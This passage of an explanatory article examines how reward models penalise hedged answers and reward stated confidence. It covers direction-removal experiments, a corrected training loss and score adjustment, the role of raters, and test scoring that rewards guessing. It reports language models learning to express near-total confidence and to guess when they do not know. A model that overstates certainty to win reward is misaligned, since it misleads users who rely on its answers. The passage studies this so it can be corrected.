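| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
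| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the models still did not follow the ideal order, which would require 100% in the third column. This is expected, because the method removes the average difference between hedged and plain answers and leaves only differences that vary from question to question.

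The remaining differences varied with whether the model had ranked the plain answers correctly. After the change, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the plain version of a right answer in 59% to 74% of pairs when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and in 23% to 51% when it had ranked them wrongly. The general penalty had hidden a tendency to score hedged versions higher when the model misjudged the answers.

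The direction also seems to capture more than one phrase. On ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, removing it changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, rated the newly preferred answers 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty on average, compared with 2.4 for the ones they replaced.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70%, but for one Skywork model, the average lead of good answers over bad ones fell from about 20 to about 5. This drop doesn't show up in a ranking test, but it might affect training, because training uses the size of the rewards.

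Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. Removing only half of the signal avoided the damage to the Llama model.

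### Earlier tests

Zhou and colleagues had already found a penalty for expressed doubt in the OpenAssistant reward model. They had it score answers to questions about countries' capitals, worded using 30 phrases that language models often use. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point lead means a rater would choose the plain reply over the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

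That figure probably overstates the penalty for hedging a complete answer. The model seems to have scored unfinished replies, such as "I think it's", and some of the hedges that Zhou and colleagues collected, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", are close to refusals. When Fein and colleagues gave the same model complete but wrong answers, it scored the plain version higher in only about two thirds of pairs.

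Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence with numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of answers, one better (chosen) and one worse (rejected), from the original RewardBench and added a line such as "Confidence: 8", with a prompt explaining the scale. The number was random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, so it was unrelated to the quality of the answer.

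The main comparison used two copies of the same answer with different numbers. The models consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one had a high number, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the numbers.

Random assignment shows that the number caused the change. But a number may affect a reward model differently from a hedge, since "Confidence: 9" looks a lot like a score of nine out of ten.

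### Rewarding confidence only on better answers

To correct this bias, Leng and colleagues continued training existing reward models on four versions of each pair: the chosen and the rejected answer, each with high and low stated confidence. They minimized the average of this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen, high})-r(\text{chosen, low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{rejected, low})-r(\text{rejected, high})\big)$$

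The first term is small when high confidence raises the chosen answer's score, and the second is small when it lowers the rejected answer's score. A reward model that adds one point for high confidence everywhere gets 0.31 on the first term and 1.31 on the second, for a total of 1.63. Ignoring confidence gives 1.39. Adding a point on chosen answers and subtracting one on rejected answers gives 0.63, so training pushes the model in that direction.

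The loss is easy to apply because it requires no information about which answers are true. But the reward model therefore learns to favour confidence in the answers that raters chose, including any confident errors they missed. Leng and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by keeping only pairs whose answers differed widely in score.

They also tried a method that leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores while the language model trains. It scores each answer without the stated confidence, which gives $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of earlier scores, $\bar r$. The adjusted reward is

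$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the running average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with 90% confidence and 2.2 with 10%. For an answer that scores 1, the same levels of confidence earn 0.2 and 1.8.

The researchers tested both methods on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how well Llama's stated confidence matched its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

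| Training of the language model | Calibration error | Accuracy | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 71.8% | 93% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 76.4% | 94% |
| With prompts that ask for confidence, original reward model | 22.2% | 77.5% | 99.7% |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 12.1% | 77.1% | 89% |
| Same prompts, adjusted scores | 4.6% | 77.0% | 82% |

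The last column adds the error to the accuracy. This gives the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level, and an upper limit on it otherwise.

The third and fourth rows make the most informative comparison, because they differ only in the reward model. With the original reward model, Llama learned to express almost complete confidence in everything. The corrected reward model reduced this with almost no loss of accuracy. Leng and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the corrected reward model cut calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points when Llama wrote out its reasoning. The accuracy gain is relative to training with the same prompts and the original reward model.

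Calibration sometimes improved even though the model's stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the probability that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.56 with the corrected reward model, compared with 0.59 before reinforcement learning. Calibration error fell because the model's stated confidence was lower overall.

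### How much of the penalty comes from raters?

Zhou and colleagues found only a slight preference for plain text over hedged text in the four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant model. That preference corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.18 for plain text, but when they tested the model, the lead was 5.9, more than 30 times as large.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the tests, since a hedge may rarely decide the choice between answers that also differ in other ways. People also react strongly when they have only a phrase to judge. In the trivia game without answers, they relied on 86% of plain replies and about 10% of hedged ones. That gap is about 4.1 on the Bradley–Terry formula's logistic scale, not far from the reward model's 5.9. The comparison is rough because relying on an answer is not the same as preferring it. Unlike those players, the reward model also penalized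 strengtheners, which scored 3.2 points less than plain replies.

A reward model could also learn to penalise every reply that expresses doubt because raters reasonably dislike non-answers. Suppose that 80% of hedged replies in a dataset are non-answers, which raters choose 10% of the time, and the other 20% are real answers, which they choose half of the time. Raters then choose hedged replies 18% of the time overall. A reward model that responds only to the hedge would score all of these replies lower than their alternatives by $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, or about 1.5, even though the raters had nothing against useful hedged answers.

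The activations of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested make this explanation plausible. A simple classifier could often use these activations to tell hedged answers from plain ones almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance after the researchers removed a single direction. So the models represent doubt as a simple feature, which training can easily link to a lower score. This doesn't show that the link arose from non-answers.

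Human raters may also have contributed little to some of the labels. One of the OpenAssistant model's four datasets is synthetic, and Skywork's preference data came from "human-AI synergy", according to its paper's title. If a language model that penalises hedges helps choose the better answers, a reward model trained on those choices can learn to penalise hedges too. In tests by Fein and colleagues, hedging reduced accuracy least for the OpenAssistant model, most of whose datasets record human choices. This is weak support for the explanation, because the model was also much older and picked the right answer about half the time even without a hedge.

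Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no numerical confidence scores, so raters can hardly have taught the reward models directly that 9 is better than 2. The models must have extended the preference from other wording or acquired it from the language models they were built on. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42" is also an unusual reply to a mathematics problem. Reward models may score unfamiliar text erratically, but that alone wouldn't explain why the scores from five models nearly all moved in the same direction.

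Human raters' choices may explain why reward models penalize hedges, but they may not explain why the penalty is so large. Experiments have tested reward models on pairs of responses that differ only in a hedge, but nobody seems to have asked human raters to choose between the same pairs.

### From the reward model to the language model

Language models trained with human feedback express more confidence than their predecessors. Zhou and colleagues found that the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version trained with human feedback used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal. In two pairs of models, Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence was more concentrated at the top of the scale after preference training. These comparisons can't separate the reward model's influence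 from other changes in training, so the experiment with the corrected reward model is better evidence.

Hosking and colleagues made a weaker comparison between Llama 2 and the larger Command model. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive, which they treat as preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness. But the two had different base models, so the difference could have existed before either was trained on feedback.

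Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. If the test instead deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when $p$ was above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the test would deduct three points for a mistake, and a model should answer only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

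Grading answers only on correctness better explains why models rarely decline to answer than why they rarely hedge. A test that asks for the capital of Vanuatu and checks only the city's name gives full marks to "I'm not sure, but I think it's Port Vila", so it doesn't discourage hedging. A reward model that penalizes doubt would discourage it by scoring that answer lower than "It's Port Vila".

Both pressures may affect the models that people use. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Reward models are unlikely to be the only cause of such overconfidence. In Leng and colleagues' experiment, Llama's average stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was already about 93% before reinforcement learning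 began, but it was right only 72% of the time.
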